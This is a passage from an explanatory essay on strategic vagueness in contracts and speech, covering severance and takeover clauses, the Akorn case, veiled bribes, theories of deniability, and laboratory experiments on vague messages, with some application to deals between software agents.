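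Repetition can make the open term work. Suppose the company hires one employee after another, and each can see how it treated the last. If it cheats once, nobody will work for it again. Let *δ* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. By cheating, the company gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, which is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. It keeps its word if that loss is greater than 1, so *δ* must be above 1/2. But if *δ* is above 2/3, the company cares enough about the future to pay even without a contract. The open term is therefore useful only when *δ* is between 1/2 and 2/3. In that range, the contract removes the temptation to pay nothing, and the company's concern for its reputation outweighs the smaller temptation to skip the severance.

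A contract can leave a party's action open in precise wording. "The employer may pay severance if it chooses" is precise because the set *R* of permitted actions plainly contains both paying and not paying, and a monitor would have no trouble applying it. Bernheim and Whinston call this strategic ambiguity, but their argument supports giving a party a clearly stated choice, not using a term like "promptly", which has no clear boundary.

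### Severance pay in California

Sanga looked for such contracts in practice by comparing California, where the law voids employees' promises not to compete, with other states, where courts generally enforce reasonable ones. The study used 422 executive employment contracts disclosed by technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. About 43% were under California law.

Only 26% of the California contracts included a promise not to compete, compared with 85% of the others. Of the California contracts that did include one, 83% spread severance payments over at least as long as the promise lasted, so the employer could stop paying if the employee joined a competitor. Outside California the figure was 24%, and companies usually paid severance in a lump sum. Severance was about equally common in both groups, which suggests that California employers were not simply more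 generous.

Sanga argues that a California court would probably refuse to enforce these instalments, because they depend on a promise that the law forbids. If so, the employee may compete and the employer may stop paying, and neither can sue. This matches the game with open severance. The companies also publish the contracts, so future employees can see what their predecessors were offered.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. The percentages imply that only about 47 of the California contracts contained a promise not to compete. The interpretation also depends on a prediction about how courts would rule, and a court could order the employer to pay the severance anyway. The contracts show only what the parties wrote, and Sanga leaves open whether former employees stayed away from competitors and whether employers paid. An experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder suggests that resentment, which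 the theory leaves out, may matter when one side holds all the discretion.

### Vague clauses in company takeovers

Choi and Triantis defend vague wording. When one company agrees to buy another, months may pass before the deal closes. Most agreements let the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" (MAC), also called a "material adverse effect" (MAE), in that time. The parties could instead use an exact test, such as a 30% fall in quarterly income, but they seldom do. The cost of drafting such a test is a poor explanation, because takeovers involve expensive lawyers and billions of dollars.

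Choi and Triantis argue that parties use vague clauses because suing over them is expensive. An exact test is cheap to apply, but it can give the wrong result, and the parties are stuck with that result. A company's share price may fall because the whole market fell, or its income may hold up for a quarter while its best customers leave. Under a vague clause, a seller that wants to force a reluctant buyer to close must first pay for a lawsuit, and a seller with a weak case may decide that it isn't worth the money.

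They illustrate this with an example, with figures in millions of dollars. A healthy target is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. If something goes badly wrong before closing, it is worth 50 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. The seller can prevent this by spending 40 on things that are hard to verify, such as keeping customers and staff happy. The seller should spend the money, because the deal then creates 60 (100 minus 40) instead of 50.

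Suppose first that the buyer must close whatever happens. The seller gets the agreed price either way, so it has no reason to spend the 40. The buyer realizes this and offers only 50.

Now suppose that the buyer may leave if an exact measure, such as reported earnings, comes out low. The measure is right 75% of the time and costs nothing to check. At a price of 100, the seller makes 60 if it invests. If it doesn't invest, the measure comes out low 75% of the time, and the parties renegotiate the price down to 50. The other 25% of the time, the measure wrongly comes out high, and the buyer must pay 100. The seller therefore gets 62.5 on average by not investing, which is more than it makes by investing. It would be better off investing only if the price exceeded about 103, but the target is never worth more than 100 to the buyer.

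Finally, suppose that the buyer may leave after a material adverse change. A lawsuit costs each side 25, and the court is right only 60% of the time. A seller that didn't invest has a 40% chance of persuading the court that nothing material happened. Winning would give it 100 for a company it values at 40, a gain of 60. The chance of winning is worth 24, less than the 25 it would cost to sue, so the seller doesn't sue and the parties renegotiate the price to 50. The seller now makes 60 if it invests and 50 if it doesn't.

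| Contract, at a price of 100 | Seller's return without investing | Seller's return after investing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer must close | 100 | 60 | No investment |
| Exact test, 75% accurate | 62.5 on average | 60 | No investment |
| Vague clause, court 60% accurate | 50 | 60 | Investment |

The vague clause does better even though the court is more expensive and less accurate than the exact test. The parties never go to court in this example, because the cost of suing deters the seller from making a bad claim.

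The result depends heavily on the cost of a lawsuit. If the amount at stake is 60, a seller with a good case expects to win 36 and one with a bad case expects to win 24. Neither will sue if a lawsuit costs more than 36, and both will if it costs less than 24. Choi and Triantis suggest that parties can adjust the stakes by fixing a fee that the buyer must pay if it leaves without good reason. They can also adjust the cost, for example by making the loser pay both sides' lawyers or by deciding who must prove what, an approach that Scott and Triantis explore in more detail.

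A fee of this kind may be necessary to stop buyers from making false claims. In the example, suppose the buyer claims a material adverse change even though the company is healthy. The seller would gain only 20 by enforcing the deal, since it values the company at 80 and the price is 100. With a 60% chance of winning, it would not spend 25 on a lawsuit. Choi and Triantis avoid this problem by assuming that the seller makes the final offer in any renegotiation, which leaves the buyer nothing to gain from bluffing. Real buyers often have more bargaining power. If the agreement sets a fee of 60, the seller's claim is worth 36 when the company is healthy and 24 when it is not, so the seller will spend 25 on a lawsuit only when the company is healthy.

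Choi and Triantis claim two further benefits. A seller that knows its business is sound can show this at signing by accepting a vague clause, which would be riskier for a weaker seller. A seller whose business is still healthy after a shock can show this by suing. But in their example of the second benefit, the expected loss from legal costs and wrong decisions is 11.3 under the vague clause and 11.88 under the exact one. The difference is small, the numbers are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that more expensive litigation would reverse the result.

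They also acknowledge that a precise term would have the same advantages if applying it required expensive evidence. For example, a promise not to disclose confidential information can be quite exact but still very costly to enforce. So the argument mainly supports making claims expensive, and vague wording is one way to do that.

### Akorn v. Fresenius and later cases

In April 2017 the German company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion, according to Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018). Akorn's business soon "fell off a cliff", a phrase quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), largely because new competition hurt Akorn much more than it hurt its rivals. Fresenius ended the agreement, and Akorn asked the Delaware Court of Chancery,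 which hears many American takeover disputes, to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

The court refused in October 2018, in a 246-page opinion. According to Potter Anderson's *Akorn, Inc., v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, the court found that Akorn's financial decline and its serious regulatory problems were each material adverse effects, and that Akorn had broken its promise to keep running the business in the ordinary way. The National Law Review explains that the court distinguished Akorn's decline from a temporary dip in the business cycle. The court asked whether the harm would last long enough to matter to a reasonable buyer taking a long view. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018).

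The case shows that a court can give a vague clause a workable meaning and enforce it. It fits less well with the idea that litigation costs discourage bad claims, because Akorn sued despite having suffered a severe decline. It likely did so partly because the stakes were so large. If Akorn's value had fallen $1 billion below the price, a 40% chance of winning would have been worth $400 million, and few trials cost nearly that much. Choi and Triantis note that lawsuits also distract managers and damage reputations, but those harms would have to be enormous to outweigh the expected gain. Akorn also had reason to think it would win, since lawyers believe that no Delaware court had previously let a buyer out of a deal on this ground.

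Since then, some lawyers have argued that the clause is no longer very ambiguous. Quinn (2021), in *Mergers, MACs, and COVID-19*, holds that modern versions assign the risk of outside events to the buyer and the risk of problems inside the seller's business to the seller. The pandemic tested this, and most deals pending when it began went ahead. In one exception, the investment firm Advent refused to close its purchase of the software company Forescout. Forescout sued, and they settled by cutting the price from $33 a share to $29. Their contract had specifically excluded pandemics from the clause, and Quinn attributes the price cut instead to a whistle-blower's email alleging improper accounting at Forescout, the kind of internal problem that the clause left with the seller.

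Naveen Thomas, a law professor, partly disagrees in *Mythical Adverse Effect*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The average definition of "material adverse effect" has nearly tripled in length over two decades as lawyers have added exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions, but nobody defines the phrase itself. Courts have made it more predictable by setting a very high bar for buyers to meet. When Thomas wrote in 2023, Akorn was still the only Delaware case in which a buyer had met it.

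Quinn and Thomas largely agree about what would happen at trial but differ about what happens before it. Thomas says that buyers with almost no chance of winning still use these claims to push down the price, and often succeed. A public claim that something is badly wrong harms the seller's reputation, and because so many facts bear on what is "material", the seller can't get the case dismissed without a trial. Quinn thinks this threat has weakened, citing how few deals were renegotiated during the pandemic. But in all three disputes that Quinn lists as litigated over the clause and then settled, the parties changed the terms of the deal.

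If Thomas is right, the cost of litigation often hurts the party with the good case. Choi and Triantis imagine a seller with a bad case who can't afford to sue, while Thomas describes a seller with a good case who settles because proving it would cost too much. Which outcome occurs depends on who has to spend money to get what they want, and a vague clause doesn't determine that by itself.

### Small deals between software agents

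Software weakens some of the ordinary reasons for leaving gaps, because a program can draft and read clauses much faster than a lawyer. The AI agents in the coloured-tile game described earlier, for example, could agree on every exchange of chips individually. But faster drafting doesn't make careful packing any easier to prove, so Bernheim and Whinston's argument still applies to software agents, provided that both agents understand the discretion and the judge respects it.

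In Sanga's game, the employee has to work out that the employer will pay severance after good conduct and withhold it after bad conduct. An agent that treats "may pay severance" as an empty phrase will compare payoffs of 1 and 2 and join the competitor, as if the contract had ruled severance out. It will also join the competitor if it treats the phrase as a firm promise, because it will then compare payoffs of 3 and 4. The open term improves the agent's conduct only if the agent correctly predicts the employer's response.

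A party can also profit from the other's uncertainty. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study deliberately ambiguous contracts offered to an agent who judges every action by the worst outcome it might bring. The contract's designer can gain from the ambiguity, and the possible gain has no limit. This is a mathematical result about one kind of cautious agent, and it doesn't show that AI systems reason that way. It does show that an open term can serve the drafter's interests at least as easily as both parties'.

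Reputation could work better or worse among programs than among people. If agents keep the same identity and share records of past deals, a buyer that withholds a deserved reward will soon have trouble finding suppliers. But the buyer has little reason to fear this if its owner can replace it with a new agent under another name. In Sanga's terms, *δ* is then close to zero, and the buyer will skip every payment that the contract doesn't require.

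Judges can destroy useful discretion when they try to help by filling gaps in a contract. Sanga cites the legal scholar Robert Scott's argument that if the parties left a term out on purpose, supplying it undoes what they were trying to achieve. An automated monitor might do this too. If it reports a buyer for breach whenever the buyer withholds an optional bonus, suppliers will learn that they can collect the bonus whether or not they took care.

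Choi and Triantis's argument is harder to apply to small deals, because it depends on disputes being worth litigating but not too cheap to litigate. Suppose two agents disagree over $60, with the same odds as in the takeover example. For the argument to hold, bringing a claim would have to cost between $24 and $36. A human court or arbitrator would probably cost far more, so neither agent would sue and a promise of "reasonable efforts" would have no legal force. An automated judge might charge a few cents, in which case an agent with a 40% chance of winning $60 would bring every claim it could. The operator could prevent this by charging a filing fee of about $30, but it would need to know roughly how accurate the judge is. The fee would also have to affect the agent's decisions, which it may not if someone else pays it.

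Automated judges may also be too predictable. Choi and Triantis's argument doesn't require a very accurate judge, but it does require the parties to pay for the judgment before they know what it will be. An agent with a copy of the judging program could test its claim in advance and file only if it would win. The fee would then no longer separate good claims from bad ones, because an agent with a bad claim would pay it whenever the judge was going to err in its favor.

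## The case that vague wording protects the speaker

In the takeover example, a vague clause leaves both companies better off. Critics of vague wording point instead to cases where a speaker uses it to get something from the listener without having to answer for what was said. Psychologists have analyzed this logic most fully for bribes.

### The veiled bribe

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) analyses an example in which a police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver can accept the ticket, openly offer money, or remark that it might be best to take care of the matter here. He doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. A corrupt officer would take the money, but an honest one might arrest him.

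Suppose the fine is $200, the bribe is $50, an arrest would cost the driver $2,000, and 60% of officers are corrupt.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers the bribe openly | $50 | $2,000 | $830 |
| Hints at the bribe | $50 | $200 | $110 |

The hint works best for the driver because only the corrupt officer acts on it. The honest officer may understand it equally well, but just writes the ticket because he could not prove in court that it was a bribe.

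Real hints are less reliable. Let *C* be the probability that a corrupt officer acts on the driver's words, and *H* the probability that an honest officer does. With the figures above, Pinker and colleagues' formula for the expected cost reduces to 200 − 90*C* + 720*H*. Hinting is therefore cheaper than silence only if the corrupt officer is more than eight times as likely to act as the honest one. If *C* is 90% and *H* is 5%, hinting costs $155 on average. If *H* rises to 12%, the average cost is about $205, more than the $200 cost of silence.

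If both kinds of officer always reacted alike, hinting would never be the driver's best choice. He should then say nothing, or offer the bribe openly if fewer than about 8% of officers were honest. So the theory requires honest officers to be more cautious than corrupt ones. Pinker and colleagues argue that they would be, because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks and a failed arrest can lead to a lawsuit. In an example from *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010), a corrupt officer acts when he is 80% sure he has heard a bribe, while an honest one waits until he is 99% sure. The driver should choose words that leave the officer's certainty between those two levels. He can also start with an apology and become more direct as he sees how the officer reacts.

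Vague wording protects a speaker when the intended hearer understands it well enough to act but anyone who would punish the speaker lacks proof. This protection also depends on innocent people using the same words, because if only bribers suggested settling things at the roadside, the suggestion would be enough to prove that the speaker was offering a bribe.

Lee and Pinker tested the theory by asking students to imagine that police had stopped them in a fictitious former Soviet republic. The students learned what share of officers were honest and what the bribe, ticket and arrest would cost, then divided 100 points among four wordings of a bribe offer, from very vague to fully open. The 23 students in the analysis preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest, and more direct ones when the ticket was expensive compared with the bribe. They also expected honest officers to be more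 hesitant than corrupt ones to act on a hint. These results are evidence of what people believe about officers, not of how officers behave. Experiments in which someone is actually watching the speaker are a more direct test.

Politeness alone doesn't explain the hints. In another of Lee and Pinker's experiments, 114 people chose what a character would say in different situations. Indirect wording was the choice of 91% for a sexual proposition, 86% for a threat, and 58% for a bribe. No more than 34% chose it when the character was asking a colleague for help with statistics, even if the colleague was a near stranger who was also the character's boss and would lose three hours by helping. Most people preferred a direct request, often with an apology.

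### From bribes to promises

The driver and the corrupt officer both want to hide their deal from a prosecutor, but a buyer who receives a vague promise will complain to the monitor if the parts come late. The supplier therefore has to persuade the buyer to rely on the promise while leaving the monitor unable to enforce it, even though the buyer can show the monitor every message. The monitor will also see what the supplier later does, so the wording has to be loose enough to be consistent with those actions.

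Hedging a promise is harder than hinting at a bribe, because a buyer who sees that the supplier has left itself a way out should trust the promise less and pay less for it. Suppose on-time delivery is worth $100 to the buyer and late delivery is worth nothing. Ten suppliers offer "reasonable efforts to deliver promptly". Eight choose these words because their carriers are unreliable, and 90% of their deliveries are on time. The other two sell to a higher bidder whenever they can, and 40% of their deliveries are on time. The buyer can't tell the suppliers apart, so it expects 80% of deliveries to be on time and pays at most $80.

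At that price, the two opportunists collect $80 for promises worth $40. The extra money comes from the careful suppliers, who get $80 for promises worth $90. The buyer breaks even on average because it has discounted the promises by the right amount.

A careful supplier might do better by promising delivery "by 17:00 on Friday". Suppose that buyers would pay $90 for that promise and that the marketplace charges a $90 fine for breaking it. The careful supplier would pay the fine one time in ten and keep $81 on average, so it should switch. An opportunist that made the same promise without changing its habits would pay the fine six times in ten and keep only $36 on average. Once the careful suppliers have switched, buyers know that anyone still promising "reasonable efforts" is an opportunist, and they pay $40 for that promise. But if the fine is $150, a careful supplier that switches keeps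 only $75 on average, so it will stick with the vague promise. The opportunists can then still hide among the careful suppliers, as the bribing driver hides among innocent ones.

Some buyers will not notice the escape route. Others may notice it and rely on the supplier anyway, because they have some hold over it besides the contract. Lee and Pinker describe a scene from the film *Schindler's List* in which Schindler tries to free some of his workers from Auschwitz. He empties a bag of diamonds onto an SS commandant's table and mentions that he has powerful friends. The commandant says he isn't accepting the diamonds, only that he is uncomfortable with them lying there, and pockets them. He grants the request without having promised anything. Schindler could count on the man's greed and fear, so he did not need a promise that he could prove. A buyer that can take its future orders elsewhere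 is in a similar position, so vague wording protects the supplier from the monitor but not from that buyer.

### Vagueness without a punisher

A speaker may also have reason to be vague when nobody is threatening punishment and the listener isn't fooled. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) shows this with a model in which one party knows a fact and the other has to act on it. In the delivery example, the supplier knows whether it has the stock, and the buyer decides how much to rely on the supplier, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The buyer wants to rely completely if the stock exists and not at all if it doesn't. The supplier wants the buyer to rely on it more than that by an amount *b*, which measures the conflict between them.

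The supplier picks a message between 0, a clear no, and 1, a clear yes. Language is imperfect, so what the buyer understands varies around the chosen message in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The buyer's reliance on the supplier then equals the probability it assigns to the stock existing. A supplier with stock always sends 1. A supplier without stock could send 0, but buyers are more likely to mistake a slightly higher message for a yes. Blume and Board call a supplier intentionally vague if it sends such a message when it could have sent a clearer one.

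They solve the model exactly for *b* = 1/2. Let *θ* be the probability, before anyone speaks, that the supplier has the stock. If *θ* is above 1/2, the supplier without stock sends

*m* = 1 − *σ*√(2 ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*))),

or 0 if this is negative. With *θ* = 3/4 and *σ* = 1/2, *m* is about 0.26. The supplier doesn't go higher because it wants the buyer to rely on it only halfway, and a message closer to 1 would tend to produce more reliance than that.

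Much of the information still gets through. With no message, the buyer would guess that the stock exists and be right 75% of the time. Calculations from the formula put this at about 82% after the vague messages, and about 87% if a supplier without stock always sent a clear no. So in this case the supplier's deliberate vagueness removes a little under half of the accuracy its messages could have added.

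How much communication survives depends on the size of the conflict, *b*. If *b* is small enough, the supplier is as clear as the language allows. Beyond that point, vagueness generally increases with *b*, although Blume and Board prove this only for stable outcomes, which the parties return to after a small disturbance. When *θ* = 3/4, communication breaks down completely once *b* reaches 3/4.

Imperfect language can even help suppliers and buyers communicate. If buyers understood every message perfectly, a supplier without stock would have to choose between a clear no and a clear yes. When *b* is above 1/2, it would always say yes, and buyers would learn to ignore it. If the language is imperfect, the supplier can send a message just short of a yes, which gives the buyer a little information. With *θ* = 3/4 and *b* between 1/2 and 3/4, they can communicate only because buyers sometimes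 misunderstand.

The driver in the bribery example hints because he might be arrested. The supplier in Blume and Board's model faces no penalty for what it says, and the buyer knows the supplier is being vague and discounts its messages correctly. If Blume and Board are right, removing the penalties for breach would not make suppliers speak clearly, because the parties would still want different things. But the model covers statements of fact, not promises, and nobody in it later compares the supplier's words with its conduct. It fits "we should have these in stock by Friday" better than "we will deliver on Friday".

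### What it means to have deniability

People often keep hinting when the hint fools nobody. Some of Lee and Pinker's students still chose fairly vague wordings after learning that every officer in the area took bribes. Pinker and colleagues explain this with the idea of common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When the boy in the story shouts that the emperor is naked, the crowd can already see it, but now each person knows that the others know, and they start to laugh. Two people can both understand a hint without either being sure that the other knows they both understood it, so they can carry on as if nobody had said anything.

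Lee and Pinker asked 31 students how certain the characters in such conversations would be of each other's meaning. All but one said that an officer would be 100% certain about an open bribe, while most put even the most obvious hint at exactly 99%. For hints, certainty fell further with each added layer of "he knows that I know". Students also thought that a woman's friend who heard later about a veiled proposition would be surer of its meaning than the woman herself, contrary to Lee and Pinker's prediction that a hint would become less certain in the retelling. Lee and Pinker treat this as a side issue, but it matters more for monitors, which also read other people's words after the event, because it suggests that distance doesn't always make a hint easier to deny.

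Philosophers disagree about what deniability is. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* sets out and criticises Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou's account, on which deniability depends on what the audience can know. A speaker has deniability if, once she denies meaning something, the audience is not justified in treating that meaning as a reason to act against her. The denial doesn't have to be believable. In one example, a white estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a historically Black town nearby, then denies that race had anything to do with it. The couple may find the denial wildly implausible and still not know enough to justify a complaint.

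Berstler accepts that this kind of deniability exists, but argues that people can also escape blame for things everyone knows they did. In one of her examples, Lucy glares at her rival Michael in a faculty meeting and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of breaking confidentiality. The whole room understands that she is accusing him. Berstler suggests that some groups allow members to attack each other through hints, but forbid anyone to treat a hint as an open attack. If Michael says the accusation hurt him, he is the one who has broken the rules. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares this to the Cold War, in which rivals fought limited proxy battles to avoid a direct war.

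Open secrets work in a similar way. Suppose everyone in an office knows that two colleagues are having an affair, but by custom nobody mentions it. If someone makes a sly joke about "extracurricular activities", the couple can't object without showing that they know what everyone else knows.

Legal rules can protect a speaker too. Berstler discusses *Bronston v. United States* (1973), in which a lawyer asked a witness under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness answered that his company had had one for about six months, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the law punishes false statements and he had only implied something false, so better evidence of what he meant would not have changed the result.

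Dinges and Zakkou doubt that social norms create a separate kind of deniability. They argue that in some supposed examples the audience doesn't quite know what the speaker meant, and in others it knows but would be foolish to respond. A buyer who depends on a supplier for next month's parts may let a broken promise pass. Berstler agrees that this isn't deniability, since the buyer might let an open breach pass just as easily. She argues that speakers can hide behind norms of the kind she describes if their groups have them, but she gives examples without measuring how common such norms are. Experiments have not settled the matter either. *Communication and deniability* (2023), a study of how people react to denials, concludes that a gap in the controls used so far, including its own, is holding back research on what people can credibly deny.

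The dispute affects what a better monitor could achieve. Suppose a supplier has promised "reasonable efforts" ten times and delivered late each time after selling stock to someone who paid more. A monitor that can read all ten negotiations and the supplier's sales records, not just the latest message and the delivery log, may be able to work out what the supplier was planning. The supplier then loses some of the deniability that Dinges and Zakkou describe. How much depends on the penalty, since evidence that justifies a warning may not justify a ban.

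If a rule or custom protects the supplier, getting better at inferring its intent may make no difference. A monitor could infer with near certainty that the supplier never meant to deliver on time, but if its operator has told it to report only breaches of what the contract states, it has nothing to report. The buyer may also know but say nothing, because suppliers avoid customers who accuse them of bad faith over wording the whole trade uses.

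Publishing the monitor's findings might help, because it would make them common knowledge, as the boy's shout did. Pinker and colleagues would expect this to force a change, since people look irrational or dishonest if they carry on as before once everyone has openly acknowledged the truth. Berstler is less optimistic because, on her account, a group's members may all know an open secret, and know that they all know it, while the norm still stops them from acting on it.

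## Whether people become vaguer when watched

Critics and defenders of vague wording expect people to use it in different circumstances. If it mainly protects the speaker, people should be vaguer when someone can catch and punish them. If it mainly helps people who are unsure what will happen or cannot settle a dispute, a monitor should make little difference. Economists and psychologists can test this in a laboratory by changing who is watching and what the watcher can do.

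### Lies that one card cannot expose

In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) had 162 people in Lyon play a game, half as project managers and half as investors. In each of 27 rounds, a computer dealt the manager three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. Only the manager saw them. The manager told the investor how many stars there were, truthfully or not, and the investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then turned over one of the three cards for both to see. An investor who invested ended the round with 300 tokens if the card showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager got 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

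If a manager announces three stars and a blank card turns up, the investor knows that the manager lied. But if the manager announces two, neither a star nor a blank can reveal a lie, because a hand with two stars contains both. A manager with one star or none can therefore announce two without risk that the card will expose the lie.

Of the 162 people, 84 changed partners every round and 78 kept the same partner throughout. Investors in both groups saw the card, so they could detect the same lies. But only investors with a fixed partner could punish a particular liar by refusing to invest again, and many did. In fixed pairs, investors invested 16% of the time after catching a lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that did not expose a lie. When partners changed, the figures were 53.5% and 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

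Managers with fixed partners lied differently. The table shows what managers who held one star announced. It omits those who announced no stars, who made up 2% or less of each group.

| Announcement by a manager with one star | Chance that the card exposes a lie | New partner each round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star (true) | None | 28.0% | 50.3% |
| Two stars | None | 44.4% | 46.3% |
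| Three stars | 2 in 3 | 25.6% | 2.5% |

Among managers who lied at least once, 83% of those with changing partners told at least one lie that a card could expose, compared with 50% of those with fixed partners. Only 9% of the first group told only deniable lies and announced three stars whenever they had them, compared with 47% of the second group. Tergiman and Villeval conclude that reputation led people to hide their lies better rather than making them fundamentally more honest.

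The figures in the table support a milder conclusion. Three-star lies fell by about 23 percentage points and true announcements rose by about 22, while two-star lies hardly changed. Across all hands, the share of untrue announcements fell from 50% to 31%. The threat of losing a partner made managers more honest overall, but it had little effect on how often they told lies that investors couldn't catch. Some managers may have moved from three stars to two while others moved from two to the truth, which would produce the same totals. Deniable lies became more common with practice. In fixed pairs, managers who could tell one did so 36% of the time in the first nine rounds and 55% of the time in the last nine.

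Tergiman and Villeval also report that managers in fixed pairs earned more if they told only deniable lies. Their earnings figures need some caution, because they include an average of 279 tokens for three-star announcements even though no manager could earn more than 230 in a round.

Every message in this game was an exact number, so none was vague. But the managers chose their statements according to what the evidence could later contradict, as a supplier does when it writes "promptly" because it expects to deliver late.

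### Hinting while a police officer watches

*What happens in vagueness* (2025) describes a game much closer to the veiled bribe. A schemer and an accomplice can take money from a third person, the mark, if they coordinate. When a "cop" was watching, the schemer was more likely to send the accomplice a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid". This usually persuaded the accomplice to join. In a second experiment, the schemers wrote their own messages, and they wrote vaguer ones when the cop was watching. These vaguer messages also recruited accomplices effectively.

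The second experiment makes the result more convincing because participants wrote freely and had to think of being vague themselves. People who choose from a short menu may pick the vague message only because the alternative sounds like a confession. The two experiments also support both parts of Pinker and colleagues' theory, since the speakers responded to the threat of punishment and the hearers still understood them. Lee and Pinker's students had only imagined such a situation.

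However, the schemer and the accomplice both profit from the deal, as do the driver and the corrupt officer. The result therefore shows that vague wording can get past an enforcer, but not that it would persuade the person it is meant to exploit.

### Vague reports instead of lies

People may also choose vague wording because they dislike lying. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) studied two players who could contribute to a shared project when only one of them knew what it was worth. When the informed player could send vague messages, these replaced many outright lies. Whether that made the players more honest depends on whether a misleading message that contains the truth counts as a lie. Tergiman and Villeval describe the same experiment as showing that vague messages increase lying by making it easier.

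*Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* (Sun and Papadokonstantaki, 2023) avoids this problem by counting a message as a lie only if it excludes the truth. In the online experiment, each person privately saw a random whole number from 1 to 10 and reported it to the experimenter, who paid more for higher numbers. People had to report a single number in one task but could report several in the other, where the experimenter picked one at random and paid that amount.

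Suppose someone draws a 3. Reporting "10" pays 10 units but is a lie. Reporting "3 or 10" pays 6.5 on average and is not a lie, since it includes the true number. In a simplified form of Sun and Papadokonstantaki's model, the value of a message *J* to someone who saw the number *i* is

average payment from *J* − *G* (if *J* leaves out *i*) + *γρ*(*J*).

Here *G* is the guilt of telling the lie, *ρ*(*J*) is how honest the audience will think the person is, and *γ* is how much the person cares about that. If reports are anonymous, the last term is the same for every message, so someone whose *G* is above 3.5 will choose "3 or 10" over "10". Nobody in this simple version would report just "3", because adding the 10 raises the payment without adding any guilt.

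Most people in the experiment used vague messages, and reports were higher on average when vague messages were available. In the anonymous sessions, people also lied less often when they could be vague. These results are consistent with people using vagueness to get some of the money they could get by lying, without telling a lie.

People used vague messages more often, and disguised them better, in sessions where the experimenter could connect each report to the person who made it. In the anonymous sessions, most vague reports combined the true number with 10. Far fewer people did this when the experimenter knew who was reporting, perhaps because "3 or 10" looks calculated. The experimenter did not punish anyone for a suspicious report, so the wish to look honest may have been enough to make people vaguer.

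Economists often use "vague" for any message that leaves several possibilities open, such as a list of numbers. Such a list differs from a word like "promptly" because anyone can tell whether 7 is on it. The economists' experiments therefore apply most directly to unspecific promises, such as "some time next week".

### Words when numbers would be clearer

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, varied speakers' incentives without adding anyone to monitor them. They paired 500 senders with 500 receivers online. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and the receiver had to guess it. The sender earned more for an accurate guess in a third of the decisions, for a high guess in another third, and for a low guess in the rest.

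Half of the senders prepared two messages each time, one giving a percentage and the other using a word from a menu of 13, as in "It is probable that you will draw a red ball." They then said which they would rather send. They preferred words 14% of the time when they wanted the receiver to be accurate, and about 39% of the time when they wanted to push the guess up or down.

Thaler and colleagues repeated the experiment with academic researchers, who had to tell government policymakers the size of an effect reported in a research paper. The researchers preferred words to numbers 13% of the time when they wanted the policymaker to be accurate, and 29 percentage points more often when they gained from a high estimate.

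Words are less precise than numbers, but some people also find them easier to understand. To separate these explanations, Thaler and colleagues gave the other half of the online senders a choice between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". The desire to persuade increased the use of ranges by 30 points. Since both messages used numbers, this suggests that imprecision was a large part of the appeal of words.

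The senders mostly reported honest numbers, even when they stood to gain from distorting them. About three-quarters of their percentages were no more than three points away from the truth in the profitable direction. They slanted their words more. Thaler and colleagues asked participants what number they thought other people would attach to each word. By that measure, senders who preferred words when trying to persuade slanted them by about 10 points more than their numbers. Someone who knew the chance was 57% might refuse to write "66 percent" but be willing to write "probable", even if the receiver took the two to mean the same thing.

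People became less precise without any threat of punishment, as in Blume and Board's model, so vague wording doesn't necessarily result from monitoring. Some senders also chose words when they had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Whether listeners see through it

Vague wording does less harm if the listener interprets it correctly. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested this with 158 people in Munich over 15 rounds. In each round, a sender learned a whole number from 0 to 5 and tried to make a receiver guess as high as possible, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. The sender could stay silent but could not lie. In the flexible version, played by 80 people, the sender could send any range that included the true number. In the precise version, played by the other 78, the sender could only send the exact number or stay silent.

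Senders in the flexible version usually did what the theory predicted. For example, a sender with a 2 typically sent "2 to 5". A suspicious receiver can work out that the number is 2, because a sender with a 3 would have sent "3 to 5" and a sender with a 4 would have sent "4 to 5". A naive receiver takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5.

Receivers' guesses in the experiment clustered at the bottom and in the middle of the range. On average, they guessed a quarter of the way up, while the true number was about an eighth of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they made the naive guess in fewer than 15% of the rounds in which they did not learn the exact number before guessing. Receivers saw the true number after each round and became more suspicious with practice.

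Banning ranges solved one problem but made senders disclose less often. They disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version but only 51.5% of the time in the precise one, because those with low numbers stayed silent. Naive receivers also misread this silence as a sign of an average number.

Naive receivers still made smaller mistakes under the precise rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It became statistically significant when Deversi and colleagues looked only at the 70% of interactions in which senders played as the theory predicted. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, so the resulting evidence is weaker than the evidence for naive receivers. They justify the restriction by arguing that experienced firms make fewer mistakes than laboratory senders, some of whom had a 5 and failed to reveal it.

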